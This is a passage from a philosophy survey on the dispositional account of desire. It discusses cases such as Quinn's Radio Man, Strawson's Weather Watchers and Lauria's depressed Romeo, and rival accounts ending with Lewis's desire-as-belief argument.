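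The role also no longer has to be limited to action. We also know that people who want tea enjoy the thought of it and notice when someone mentions it, and we could add these connections to the list. We would then have broad dispositionalism, which Eric Schwitzgebel defends in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024). He holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act and react in a characteristic pattern. Anyone who thinks that only action matters has to give a reason for leaving out these other connections.

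### Canada at three in the morning

Someone who wants to visit Canada this summer still wants to when she is asleep. This is hard to explain if, as Daniel Friedrich has suggested, wanting something means feeling a need for it. Friedrich recognizes this and offers weaker versions of his view, on which a desire only has to be capable of producing the feeling. Pineda-Oliva replies that people who think desires are dispositions to act could agree with that.

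On the dispositional account, a sleeping person still has desires, just as a glass is still fragile when nobody is striking it. In Pineda-Oliva's version, the disposition is triggered when the person perceives, remembers or believes that the circumstances are right. This version also covers someone who wants the temperature to drop but doesn't know how to lower it, since she would try if she came to believe that she could. But some desires, such as wishing one had never been born, seem to leave nothing to try.

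The account treats outweighed desires in much the same way. Nora's phone call would be a counterexample if being disposed to make tea simply meant that she would make it given the chance, but the padded glass is a reason to think dispositions don't work that way. Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine assumptions behind some of the usual objections to the account.

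A sleeping person is a harder case than the comparison with a glass suggests. Suppose Nora eats a salty dinner and slowly gets thirstier during the night. When she wakes, she will go straight to the tap whether she already wanted water in her sleep or only began to want it on waking, so it isn't obvious which is true. If a desire is an inner state with a certain causal role, the answer depends on whether the state that sends her to the tap was already there while she slept.

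## Can someone be disposed to act without desiring?

If a desire is just a disposition to act, nobody could have the right sort of disposition without having the desire. Stampe offered his nervous tennis server as a counterexample. A better-known one comes from Warren Quinn's essay "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993).

### Radio Man

Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on radios. Whenever he sees that a nearby radio is off, he tries to turn it on, other things being equal. He isn't trying to hear music, the news or anything else, and turning on the radio serves no further end. Philosophers now call him Radio Man.

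Quinn thinks this state gives Radio Man no reason to turn on radios, even when he would lose nothing by doing so. The state may help explain what caused him to turn on a particular radio, but it doesn't make doing so sensible. Whether he *wants* to turn on radios is a separate question, and Quinn says he is not at all sure of the answer. Later writers sometimes miss this, as when Pineda-Oliva takes Quinn to conclude that the state can't be a desire.

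Some retellings also change the case. In Graham Oddie's version, a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), a malevolent demon has planted a chip in Radio Man's brain. He dislikes turning radios on and dislikes the noise they make, but can't stop himself. If asked whether he wants them on, he says no. Oddie contrasts him with Radiowoman, who behaves the same way but finds the prospect of a radio being on alluring, and is satisfied when she hears it. We would naturally say that she wants the radio on and he doesn't, but our reluctance to credit Oddie's Radio Man with a desire may come from his dislike, which Quinn never mentioned.

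### From reasons to desire

Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, answer no to both of Quinn's questions, and use the first answer to reach the second. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for them to believe, on reflection alone, that they have one.
2. It would not be rational for Radio Man to believe this about turning on radios.
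3. So he has no reason to turn them on.
4. Every basic desire gives the person who has it some reason to act.
5. So Radio Man has no basic desire to turn on radios.

A basic desire is one that doesn't rest on other desires or on beliefs. Radio Man has no further end in turning on radios, so if he wants to turn them on at all, his desire is basic. The reasons here concern what is rational given a person's information. In an example from Bernard Williams, someone who wants gin has good grounds for thinking his cocktail contains gin, but it actually contains petrol. He has a reason of this kind to drink it, although drinking it would be a bad idea. Other reasons can also outweigh such a reason.

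Smithies and Weiss support the first premise with Ned Block's imaginary "super-blindsighter", who forms reliable beliefs about objects in a part of his visual field where he has no conscious sight. He seems to have no reason to hold these beliefs until he finds out how reliable they are. The premise would also explain why it is irrational to do something while doubting that one has any good reason to do it. Critics say that the premise demands too much reflection from ordinary agents. Smithies and Weiss reply that it can be rational to believe something one is unable to work out. Holmes and Watson have the same evidence that Moriarty is the murderer, but only Holmes can see what it shows. This reply is less convincing for a hungry animal. Smithies and Weiss say the animal has a reason to look for food, but it is much further than Watson from being able to form the relevant belief.

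Smithies and Weiss give two grounds for the second premise. Radio Man could learn that he has the disposition only by observing his own behaviour, and even if he knew about it, being disposed to do something doesn't count in favour of doing it. The first ground is doubtful. Smithies and Weiss assume that Radio Man acts intentionally, so that he will enter a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes someone has wired them up with explosives. A man who searches for radios in this way would normally know what he was looking for without watching himself. The second ground is very close to Quinn's original verdict, which is plausible, but Smithies and Weiss had hoped to support that verdict with an argument.

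The fourth premise is harder to defend. They argue that, in our ordinary way of thinking, desires give people reasons as well as moving them, and that nothing counts as a desire unless it does both. Yet they accept that some desires give no reasons. If someone wants to avoid a neighbour because of paranoid beliefs about her, his desire gives him no reason to avoid her. They therefore limit the premise to basic desires. But if the paranoid man's desire is still a desire, then a state can count as a desire without giving reasons, and it is unclear why basic desires should be different.

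Basic desires can also be silly. Smithies and Weiss say that Davidson's man with a yen to drink a can of paint has a reason to drink it, though the prospect of being sick heavily outweighs that reason. Jonathan Dancy holds that wanting to do something silly doesn't make it any less silly. People often say "no reason" when they mean "no good enough reason", so Smithies and Weiss may be right. But if Dancy is right, the man has a desire without a reason, and the step from reasons to desire fails.

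Smithies and Weiss also argue that what Radio Man lacks is any tendency to *feel* drawn to turning on radios. A feeling of attraction presents its object in a favourable light, and a person can notice this on reflection. The feeling needn't be present all the time. Someone who hates tomatoes may feel no revulsion as she avoids them at a salad bar while deep in conversation, but she would if she thought about eating one. Smithies and Weiss conclude by elimination that basic desires give reasons only because they are feelings of this kind or dispositions to have them. They argue that a visual experience with no feeling in it is neutral, a belief that something is good needs reasons of its own, and a bare disposition to act gives no reasons.

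Someone who doubts the verdict on Radio Man will reject the last of these eliminations. But a feeling would not obviously make his behaviour more sensible. Suppose he feels a rush of attraction toward every silent radio but doesn't think turning it on is good in any way. Quinn would presumably still say that he has no reason to do it, since he held that a person must think their action leads to something good or away from something bad.

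### Tics and noisy rooms

Pineda-Oliva defends the dispositional account by arguing that Radio Man does want to turn on radios. He thinks the case seems odd because Radio Man acts only for the sake of the action itself. People sometimes do this, as when someone follows a bird's flight just because they want to. To remove the oddness, Pineda-Oliva has the demon give its victim a disposition to be in noisy places instead. When this man enters a quiet room, he may turn on a radio, open the windows to let in the traffic noise, or start singing. We would readily say that he wants noise.

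This is a good reply about desire, but not about reasons. Pineda-Oliva says that Radio Man's disposition also gives him a reason, at least in the sense in which desires "rationalize" the actions they cause. In another chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker explain that an action is rationalized in this minimal sense once we can see what goal the agent was pursuing, even if there was no good reason to pursue it. Quinn was asking for more than that, and the man who seeks noise may be no better able to say what is good about it. A defender of the dispositional account would do better to accept Quinn's answer about reasons and hold that a person can want something that isn't sensible to pursue.

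Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, think that Quinn hasn't told us enough about Radio Man to settle whether he wants to turn on radios. If his arm shoots out whenever he passes a radio, his fingers close on the knob and his wrist turns, then his behaviour is like blinking, and he doesn't want to do it. But if he also thinks about turning on radios, plans how to do it and objects when something gets in his way, it would be odd to deny that he wants them on, even if he denies it himself. Ex-smokers often say they have no desire to smoke even when they feel the urge, and Copp and Sobel take them to mean that they don't endorse the urge. They add that a baby can want its mother to cuddle it without having any idea of what is good or desirable.

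The better versions of the dispositional account don't count the tic as a desire, because they require that a person be ready to use whatever means he believes will work. If the radio had no knob, the man with the twitching arm would do nothing, while the other man would look for the remote control. But Copp and Sobel's fuller description also includes ways of thinking and reacting, which belong to broad dispositionalism. Suppose we remove these and leave a man who resourcefully turns on every radio he finds, never thinks about radios at other times and doesn't mind when he fails. The simple account implies that he wants them on. Döring and Eker hold that a disposition to act is necessary for desire but not sufficient, so they can deny that he does. Intuitions about someone so strange are probably weak evidence.

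### Habits and compulsions

Timothy Schroeder has objected to the dispositional account that habits dispose people to act without being desires. Pineda-Oliva, for example, got into the habit as a child of pacing up and down when answering the phone, so when it rings he stands up and starts walking. He agrees that habits are not desires, but says the account can exclude them. A habit needs a specific stimulus and always leads to the same behaviour, whereas many different things can set off his desire to visit Canada, and that desire can lead him to do many different things.

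More complicated habits don't fit this description so well. Suppose Nora sets off for the station on a Saturday and absent-mindedly takes the road to her office, stopping at the lights and going round some roadworks. Her behaviour is quite flexible, but she has no desire to go to the office. The account can still correctly imply that she lacks this desire, because she will turn round as soon as she realises where the road leads, whereas someone who wanted to be at the office would keep going.

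Compulsions are harder to exclude. T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) mentions a person with a compulsion to wash her hands. He thinks the compulsion might count as a desire if, for example, she constantly thinks that her hands are dirty. On the dispositional account, she wants to wash her hands if she would look for another basin when the tap was dry, however much she wishes she didn't want to. Copp and Sobel are willing to call this a compulsive desire.

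Not every irresistible urge is a desire, however. Smithies and Weiss cite the urge to vomit, which presents vomiting as inevitable but not as attractive. The dispositional account also excludes this urge, but without mentioning feelings, because a person who has it is not usually disposed to do whatever she thinks will make her vomit, and may well take a pill to prevent it. So calling the handwasher's compulsion a desire does not make the account trivial.

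### Going without wanting to

Intentions are a more serious problem, because they do make people ready to use whatever means they believe will work. A patient who has decided to have a tooth filled will take the steps she believes are needed, yet she may say she doesn't want the filling at all. Even if she wants it as a means to healthy teeth, her intention is still a disposition to get the filling, and on Bratman's view it is not a desire of any kind.

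Pineda-Oliva replies that an intention, unlike a desire, also has the function of monitoring an ongoing action and adjusting it in response to feedback. He adds that this makes it impossible to have incompatible intentions, though Bratman claimed only that having them is irrational. Pineda-Oliva concludes that desires are dispositions with a particular causal role, and suggests calling his view the "functional-motivational theory". He regards this as a matter of terminology, but it changes the account, because being disposed to bring something about is no longer enough for desiring it. Someone who accepts Sinhababu's claim that intentions consist of desires and beliefs can avoid this change.

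People also act because they think they ought to. Suppose Nora goes to a tenants' meeting for this reason alone. She would much rather stay at home, but when the bus doesn't come, she walks. Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), allows that someone like Nora has a desire to go. He distinguishes unmotivated desires such as hunger, which come over us, from motivated desires, which we have because of reasons we recognise. Nora's desire would be motivated. In Nagel's view, we can ascribe it to her just because the thought that she ought to go moved her, so it doesn't explain *why* the thought moved her. McDowell holds that such a judgment can lead to action without any prior desire. Scanlon says that when he examines cases of acting on a reason, the only source of motivation he finds is his taking something to be a reason.

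Copp and Sobel reply that the judgment can't be the whole explanation even on Scanlon's view, since he says only that it is enough to move a *rational* person. Nora must also be disposed to do what she judges she has reason to do, and we might describe this disposition as a desire. She needn't mention it when she explains why she went. Similarly, a man who breaks off a conversation with his wife to stop their child falling downstairs needn't add that he loves the child, though his love is part of the explanation. If Scanlon would still rather not call Nora's disposition a desire, Copp and Sobel think a follower of Hume can call it "desire-like" and lose nothing important.

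Like Michael Smith's argument, this reply risks being trivial. If "desire" covers any state that moves people to act, then nobody acts without a desire, and Scanlon finds the claim plausible in that broad sense. Copp and Sobel avoid the problem by counting as desires only attitudes that can't be true or false. The claim is then that a judgment like Nora's moves people to act only in combination with such an attitude, which McDowell can deny.

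The dispositional account has no such restriction, so it implies that Nora wants to go to the meeting whether a judgment or something else disposes her to go. The account still excludes tics and habits, but it leaves out the distinction Nora makes when she says that she is going although she doesn't want to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a defender could add a further condition, such as a disposition to take pleasure in the result, which Nora presumably lacks. But pleasure seems to be the wrong condition. Döring and Eker point out that a person can strongly want to attend a close relative's funeral without being at all disposed to enjoy it.

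### Who has to worry about Radio Man?

Many philosophers believe that desires give people reasons to satisfy them, and some believe that only desires do. Anyone who combines the first view with the dispositional account has to say that Radio Man has a reason to turn on every radio in the building. Quinn's case is a good objection to holding both views. It does not refute the dispositional account as a theory of what moves agents, since treating Radio Man as wanting radios on correctly predicts what he will do.

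Intentions and duty count against the account as a theory of what moves agents. Unless intentions are made of desires, a state other than desire often disposes people to bring things about. And if "desire" means what Nora means by "want", her trip to the meeting is a counterexample too. A defender can use the word more broadly, but then we can know that Nora desires to go without knowing whether she would stay at home if she stopped believing she ought to be there.

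## Can someone desire without being disposed to act?

When Nora walked to the tenants' meeting, she was disposed to do something she apparently didn't want to do. The opposite case would be someone who wants something but isn't disposed to act on it, meaning they would do nothing to get it in any circumstances. Janet, who craves a mango but won't go shopping, is not a counterexample, because she would get one if it were less trouble.

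### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who live rooted to the ground and care deeply about the local weather. They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, but their bodies give them no way of acting, and Strawson stipulates that they are not even disposed to act. Döring and Eker, who quote his description in their chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, add that the creatures can't perform mental acts either, so images come to them but they can't decide to imagine something. They also know they can't change the weather. Strawson claims that they can still want it to be sunny.

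Strawson includes desires in his description, which assumes what a defender of the dispositional account denies. It is fairer to describe only the creatures' thoughts and feelings, and then ask whether they want anything. Suppose one of them, whom Döring and Eker call Wendy, is delighted when it snows, miserable when it rains, and spends the autumn thinking eagerly about snow. It would be natural to say she wants it to snow. We might doubt that a creature could have such thoughts without ever directing its own attention, but the case contains no obvious contradiction.

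Döring and Eker reply that Wendy does have dispositions to act, although they can never manifest. If she could picture things at will and thought that picturing a snow shower would help to cause one, she would picture snow. She would not picture rain if she thought that would cause rain. By hypothesis, Wendy can't do anything at will, so the condition is impossible in both cases. On the standard theory, any statement with an impossible condition is trivially true, so it would also be true that she would picture rain, and Wendy would be as disposed to bring about rain as snow. Döring and Eker reject this part of the theory. They think facts about Wendy as she is now make it true that she would picture snow and false that she would picture rain.

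Strawson's objection to replies of this kind is that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning something into an agent. In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) illustrates the point with his own disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*. A pile of the chemicals that make up his body has no such disposition, even though it would applaud if someone organised it into Milligan. But Wendy isn't much like the pile, because she already likes snow and dislikes rain, whereas nothing about the chemicals favours applauding over booing.

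Our only reason for being confident that Wendy would picture snow is that we already think she wants it. This is a problem for Döring and Eker's reply, because on the dispositional account her wanting is supposed to consist in that disposition. A paralysed person who wants a drink is different, because repairing the damaged nerves would restore a connection that used to be there. Wendy's delight in snow has never been connected to action, so anyone who gave her the power to act would have to decide how to connect the two. It is hard to believe that what she wants now depends on that decision.

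If Wendy wants snow, desire doesn't require a disposition to act. That leaves open what desire is. Strawson went on to tie it to pleasant and unpleasant feelings. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees that the Weather Watchers refute the action-based view, but he finds little argument for the link to feelings. A broad dispositionalist could say that Wendy has most of the dispositions that make up a desire and lacks only those that concern action.

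### The unopened letter

People also seem to want things that no action could bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three examples from Timothy Schroeder's work: someone might want pi to be a rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers, which it isn't), want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour whatever she does. A more ordinary example is a woman about to open a letter from the hospital who wants her test results to be clear, though she knows that nothing she does will change them.

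The committee case is the easiest of these to answer, at least if the candidate wants the committee to choose her without her intervention. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, calls such desires "self-passive" and adds the example of wanting one's child to pass her exams on her own. These desires look absurd on the dispositional account, since a parent disposed to bring about the pass would help, and then the child wouldn't have passed on her own. Wall argues that they are not counterexamples, and Döring and Eker explain why the committee case isn't one. The candidate is disposed to *refrain* from interfering, and if she heard that a well-connected uncle was about to phone the committee, she would ask him not to. But if she wants the committee to choose her whatever she does, refraining seems as pointless as interfering, and the case is more like the letter case.

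One reply to the remaining examples is that they are wishes, not desires. On Döring and Eker's view, a person can't desire something if she thinks nothing she could do would help bring it about. She doesn't have to know of a way to help, as long as she hasn't ruled one out. Wendy and the woman with the letter have ruled it out, so they only wish. Grammar gives this view some support, since we can say "I wish that he were here" but not "I want that he were here". Still, Döring and Eker admit that a grieving person can naturally say "I want him back!", and they have to treat this as a report of a wish.

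This reply makes the difference between a wish and a desire depend on what the person believes. Suppose the parents of a sick child think nothing can be done, and then a doctor tells them about a new drug. They start making phone calls, but it would be odd to say that until then they hadn't wanted her to recover. We also risk making the account true by definition if we call any desire without a disposition to act a wish. Döring and Eker avoid this risk, but only because they think wishes dispose people to act too.

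The other reply, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia cites Wall, is that the disposition exists but nothing is likely to trigger it. Timothy Schroeder imagines an ancient Greek mathematician who wants pi to be irrational but can do nothing about it. Döring and Eker reply that he would act if he came to believe he could affect whether pi is irrational. He will never believe this, so his disposition is never triggered, like the fragility of a glass that nobody strikes. Such a desire may even show in action, as when the woman with the letter crosses her fingers before she opens it.

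This reply forces us to decide how much we may change a person when we ask what she would do. Milligan points out that Gandhi would have tried to commit serial murder if he had come to believe that it was desirable and that the time was right, but it would be absurd to conclude that he had a murderous disposition. Milligan therefore says that a trigger can't include a change in someone's beliefs about what is desirable or about which acts would bring about what they desire. By this rule, the mathematician is disposed only to acquire a disposition to act.

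Milligan is right to exclude changes in what a person finds desirable, because these would give Gandhi a new aim. Learning about means is different because it leaves a person's aims as they were. A man who would poison his uncle as soon as he found out which mushrooms were deadly is already dangerous. The dispositional account also needs to count learning about means as a trigger, since it takes Nora's desire for tea to be a disposition to do whatever she comes to believe will get her some.

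Milligan's main example is harder to answer. A man's best friend has written a paper claiming that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is just water. The man doesn't care about planets, but he wants his friend to be right, so he wants Torter to be water. Milligan says that this desire, which would be whimsical on its own, has a "borrowed seriousness". It needn't make the man frustrated or restless. Even if he came to believe that he could turn Torter into water, doing so wouldn't make the paper right about what Torter was when his friend wrote it. The man wants something to be true already, as does the woman with the letter, who wants to have been healthy when the hospital tested her. We can still ask what they would do if they thought they could change the past, but our answer would depend, as it did with Wendy, on what we already take them to want.

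### Depressed Romeo

In his chapter of the collection, Lauria imagines a Romeo whose depression has taken away all his dispositions to act. Romeo still wants Juliet to fare well, believes he could help her, and has no stronger desire that gets in the way. Lauria stipulates that the illness has damaged Romeo's motivational system and not merely masked a disposition. He adds that patients with Parkinson's disease or akinetic mutism, a condition in which people hardly move or speak, can show this kind of inertia while still seeming to have desires. Romeo also seems irrational, and Lauria takes this to suggest that a desire gives someone a reason to be disposed to act, and is therefore not the disposition itself.

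Pineda-Oliva finds the Romeo example "utterly unconvincing" and doubts that it is conceivable. He also argues that Lauria posits two states, a desire and the motivation it causes, when one is enough. On Pineda-Oliva's view, seeing something good in Juliet's welfare would normally motivate Romeo directly, without a separate desire in between. Pineda-Oliva can fairly ask Lauria for a better argument, but a preference for simpler theories can't show that the example is inconceivable.

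Most people would say that Romeo still wanted Juliet to be well if he wept on hearing that she was ill, but few would say so if he felt nothing. His feelings seem to make the example plausible, and they count towards a desire on broad dispositionalism but not on the simple account. The medical cases are less clear, because a patient who doesn't act may have a disposition to act that the illness is blocking. If a drug got him moving and he immediately phoned his daughter, we still wouldn't know whether the drug had unblocked an old disposition or restored a lost one.

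### Coffee and sleep

An illness can mask a patient's disposition only if a mask can be inside the person. The same is true of Nora's desire to finish a phone call, which was supposed to mask her disposition to make tea. Philosophers have commonly denied that masks can be internal. Padding is separate from a glass, so we can remove it without changing the glass. If a mesh cast into the glass kept it from breaking, we might say instead that the glass was not fragile. Similarly, if something about Nora herself keeps her in her chair, perhaps she isn't disposed to make tea. The dispositional account would then imply that she doesn't want tea.

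Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and dispositions*, describes a woman who wants coffee because she loves the taste, but also wants to refrain because she wants to sleep. Ashwell argues that the woman has conflicting dispositions to drink the coffee and to leave it. She thinks philosophers have overlooked such conflicts because they concentrate on beliefs, which usually cohere. If the woman leaves the coffee, we can say that her desire for sleep has masked her disposition to drink it.

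Ashwell defends internal masks in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010). The central argument against them assumes that typical dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that they depend only on what the thing itself is like. If so, it can seem that everything inside the thing helps determine its dispositions, and that only something outside could interfere with them. Ashwell argues that people who accept this assumption should also accept internal masks. Those who reject it can't use the argument, which depends on it. She also argues that anyone who believes in masks at all should allow internal ones. This seems right, since it would be strange if a padded glass stopped being fragile when someone glued the padding to it.

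Internal masks explain ordinary conflicts better than they explain Romeo's case. The woman who leaves her coffee at night will drink some at breakfast, so we have independent evidence of her disposition. We have no such evidence for Romeo, and if we could always suppose that something inside a person was masking a disposition, no amount of inaction would count against the dispositional account.

### Alvarez on the first sign of a desire

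In another chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, Maria Alvarez argues that a person has a desire only if it has already shown itself in some way or is doing so now. On her view, desires differ from fragility, since a glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. A desire may show itself in an action, but also in a thought, a cheer, a blush or a rumbling stomach. She compares having a desire to being a smoker. Someone can be a smoker while not smoking, but not if they have never smoked. Alvarez means this as a claim about what desires are, not just about how we find out about them.

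One might object that something could mask every sign of a desire. Alvarez replies that a paralysed person would still have thoughts and feelings, and that only a coma or death would prevent every sign. A person in a coma can keep the desires she had before, but Alvarez finds it implausible that she could acquire new ones. If she wakes wanting something new, we have no grounds for saying that she wanted it before she woke. This suggests that when Nora gets thirsty in her sleep, she starts to want water only when she wakes, unless a dream or a dry mouth counts as a sign.

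A blog post, Atheist Ethicist's *Desires 2008* (2018), offers a counterexample. Members of a species have inherited a strong aversion to spiders, and some of them grow up on a planet that has none. They have never seen or heard of a spider, but they would recoil from one. The post suggests that they had the aversion all along, since it is hard to see what else could explain why they recoil the first time. Alvarez could say that they had inherited only a tendency to *acquire* the aversion. But nobody would say that a glass merely tends to become fragile when struck, and it is unclear why aversions should be different. Alvarez shows that we often have no grounds for ascribing a desire before its first sign, but this doesn't show that there was no desire, and here the inherited mechanism does provide some grounds.

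Alvarez's view affects how desires explain actions. If a desire begins only when it first shows itself, it can't be an earlier state that produced that first sign. She suggests that we explain an action by placing it in a pattern of behaviour, thoughts and feelings that is characteristic of the desire. She does not deny that such explanations are causal in some sense.

### Hyman on dispositions as causes

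In *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains*, John Hyman defends a more straightforwardly causal view, arguing that recent work on dispositions can resolve the old dispute over whether reasons are causes. He takes a desire to be a disposition that shows itself mainly in behaviour aimed at satisfying it, and in being glad if it is satisfied or sorry if it is frustrated. Severin Schroeder, who argues against Hyman in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions* (2019), reads him as holding that Davidson and his Wittgensteinian opponents both mistakenly took causation to be a relation between events governed by laws. Without that restriction, a disposition can also be a causal factor.

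Hyman applies this to cases like Davidson's climber. He compares the climber to a man who takes a sleeping drug before driving, becomes drowsy, crashes and is knocked unconscious. The drug causes the man to lose consciousness, but not in the way sleeping drugs normally do. Similarly, the climber's desire to be rid of the weight causes his hold to loosen, but the loosening is not a manifestation of that desire. Hyman accepts that we can't spell out the right kind of causal connection in general, but he still thinks explanations by desires are causal.

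Severin Schroeder objects that mentioning a disposition describes a pattern rather than naming a cause. If a man responds to grave news with a silly joke and we call him flippant, we mean that he often does this sort of thing. A "disposition" that lasted two minutes and showed itself once would therefore explain nothing. This may be true of flippancy, but it isn't true of fragility. A glass breaks only once, perhaps a minute after someone made it, but when we hear that it broke because it was fragile, we still learn that the blow need not have been hard.

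Schroeder's other objection is more serious. He imagines buying a bicycle when he wants to go on weekend tours, support the local shop and look sporty to his neighbours. He can honestly say that he bought it for the tours, but he can't observe which desire caused the purchase, or how. If his reason were whichever desire caused the purchase in the right way, he apparently wouldn't know his reason. Hyman could accept that people are sometimes wrong about their reasons. John, for example, sincerely denied that he went to the newspaper stand to look at himself, and the owner could test his denial by taking down the mirrors.

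## Do other accounts of desire do better?

On the simple dispositional account, Nora's pleasant thoughts about tea and her sense that having some would be a good idea are side effects of her disposition to get it. On rival accounts, her desire is one of these effects, or something that produces them.

### Pleasure

On the pleasure-based account, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it doesn't. This fits Nora's remark that she went to the tenants' meeting without wanting to, since she took no pleasure in the prospect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Galen Strawson, who invented the Weather Watchers, also argues that no state can be about anything without consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states closest to desire.

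The main difficulty is that pleasure seems to be an effect of desire. Nora is pleased to get her tea because she wanted it, and a cause must be distinct from its effect. This is a serious problem for Carolyn Morillo, who identifies desires with episodes of pleasure. It is less serious for the dispositional version, since a disposition to be pleased can help explain the pleasure, much as fragility helps explain why a glass broke.

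### Seeming good

Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to appear good to you. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and another glass of wine can likewise seem good to someone who believes it would be a mistake. In his chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, Oddie argues that appearances of goodness give us some reason to judge that things are good, just as visual appearances give us some reason to believe what we seem to see. Appearances of goodness would also explain why desires give people reasons to act.

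Animals are a problem for this account. Rats seem to want to get away from cats and to be near other rats, but they don't seem to represent anything as good. If rats can want things without representing them as good, it is unclear why people should be different. Oddie could say that food looks good to a hungry rat even though the rat has no concept of goodness. We would then need a way to distinguish this appearance from the rat's readiness to go and eat.

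Federico Lauria proposes instead that to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be. He means "ought" as in "cancer ought not to exist", which doesn't imply that anyone has a duty to bring this about. His best argument is that an account based on action can't easily explain how a desire can be satisfied when the person has done nothing to satisfy it. Suppose Romeo wants to see Juliet and could arrange a meeting by letter, but runs into her in Venice before he has written it. His desire is satisfied even though he did nothing. A defender of the action-based account can reply that a desire is satisfied by the result that the disposition tends to produce, even when chance produces it.

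Olivier Massin, in another chapter, gives a different reason to prefer "ought" to "good". If someone wants to wear a hat, he is averse to not wearing one. Obligation works the same way, since we are forbidden not to do what we are obliged to do. Goodness does not, since wearing a hat can be elegant without a bare head being bad. But appealing to "ought" makes the problem of animals worse, because representing something as what ought to be seems to require even more sophistication than finding it good.

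### Sam at Niagara Falls

Sam wants to see Niagara Falls, and Mary takes him there. If he says "I want to see Niagara Falls" while looking at them, she will be puzzled. People normally stop wanting something once they believe it has happened, a principle Lauria calls the death of desire. But seeing the Falls still seems good to Sam while he looks at them, so wanting something apparently can't be the same as its seeming good.

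Oddie replies by distinguishing thin desires from prospective ones. To have a thin desire for something is just to prefer it to its absence. A prospective desire also requires some uncertainty about whether it is or will be the case. In Oddie's example, Héloïse doesn't know whether God exists but very much wants him to. She reads a proof that convinces her he does, and is deeply satisfied. Later she reads an argument that convinces her there is no God, and her desire is frustrated. Her preference is the same throughout, but her prospective desire ends when she becomes certain either way. Sam has likewise lost only a prospective desire.

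Pineda-Oliva objects that this makes the death of desire true by definition, when it ought to follow from what desire is. He also objects that someone choosing between two things he dislikes may prefer one without desiring it. The second objection is weaker, because Oddie compares a thing only with its absence. If a patient must have either an injection or a pill, and hates both but prefers the pill, it is natural to say he wants the pill.

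Lauria's own answer is that norms also disappear once they are met. Once Sam has answered a question he ought to answer, he no longer ought to answer it. Pineda-Oliva replies that a rule against smoking in class still applies when nobody is smoking. Lauria accepts that some norms survive, but says that the matching desires survive too, as when someone who treats other people with respect still wants to. Pineda-Oliva thinks such a desire is only in the process of being satisfied, like the desire for a long and healthy life.

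The dispositional account seems to do better here, because people don't usually try to bring about what they think has already happened. Lauria disagrees. Suppose Othello has just drunk a gin and tonic and believes he can travel back in time. He might still be disposed to bring it about that he has that very drink, though he no longer wants it. Defenders of the account can't easily dismiss this example as far-fetched, since they rely on equally strange beliefs to explain how someone can want pi to be a rational number.

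The principle is less general than it looks. A woman who wants to be warm, and is warm, will get up and shut the window if it blows open. It would be odd to say that she stopped wanting to be warm when she noticed that she was. Oddie makes a similar point by imagining that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 election. She would no longer want to *become* the first female president, since nobody can do that twice, but she could still want to *be* president. So the death of desire applies mainly to desires for events, which weakens it as an objection to Oddie.

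### A message about a job

On T. M. Scanlon's account, someone desires a thing if the thought of it keeps coming to her in a favourable light, so that her attention is drawn insistently to what seem to be reasons for it. This describes cravings well, including those a person wishes would go away. But desire directs attention to much besides reasons. If Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, she will notice people discussing the game and chances to find out the score, neither of which is a reason for Ohio State to win. Scanlon also offers only a sufficient condition, so his account allows for desires that don't hold a person's attention.

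Alex Gregory goes further and holds that to want to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it. He argues that desires, unlike appearances, are subject to rational control. The bent stick still looks bent after we learn that it is straight, but people often stop wanting something when they learn that they have no reason to pursue it. Animals are again the obvious difficulty. Gregory suggests that they may have a minimal grasp of reasons, or that they have drives rather than desires. Another difficulty is that people often believe they have good reason to go to the gym but say they don't want to. Gregory replies that they do want to and lack only the motivation.

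A simpler view of this kind is that wanting something is believing that it would be good. David Lewis argued in 1988 that this view conflicts with decision theory. Let C be how confident a rational agent is of a proposition, and V how much she wants it to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) writes A° ("A halo") for the proposition that A would be good. The view is then that V(A) always equals C(A°). Lewis also relied on an assumption called Invariance. According to *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, this is the assumption that how desirable something is doesn't depend on whether it is true. In a simplified version of the argument, the key step is:

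```
Desire as belief:       V(A)   = C(A°)
After learning A:       V_A(A) = C(A° given A)
Invariance:             V(A)   = V_A(A)

Therefore:              C(A°)  = C(A° given A)
```

In words, learning that A is true can't change how confident she is that A would be good. This must hold whatever else she learns, which is impossible.

Suppose Nora has applied for a job. She thinks there is an even chance that she will get it and an even chance that getting it would be good, and she considers the two questions unrelated. A friend who knows both answers tells her that at least one of them is yes. This rules out one of four equally likely possibilities. Getting the job would be good in two of the remaining three, so her confidence that it would be good rises to two thirds. But if she then learned that she had got the job, her confidence would fall back to a half. She would therefore have to want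 the job to degree two thirds and also to degree one half.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replies that desire should match *expected* goodness, which depends on both how good a thing might be and how likely it is to be that good. This is more plausible anyway, since Nora may be certain that a cup of tea would be slightly good and think there is an even chance that the job would be wonderful, yet reasonably want the job more. Broome shows that his version is consistent with decision theory, but he adds that followers of Hume should accept it too, because it concerns how strong a rational person's desires should be and leaves open whether they are beliefs. A later paper, *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, proves that even Broome's version can satisfy three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

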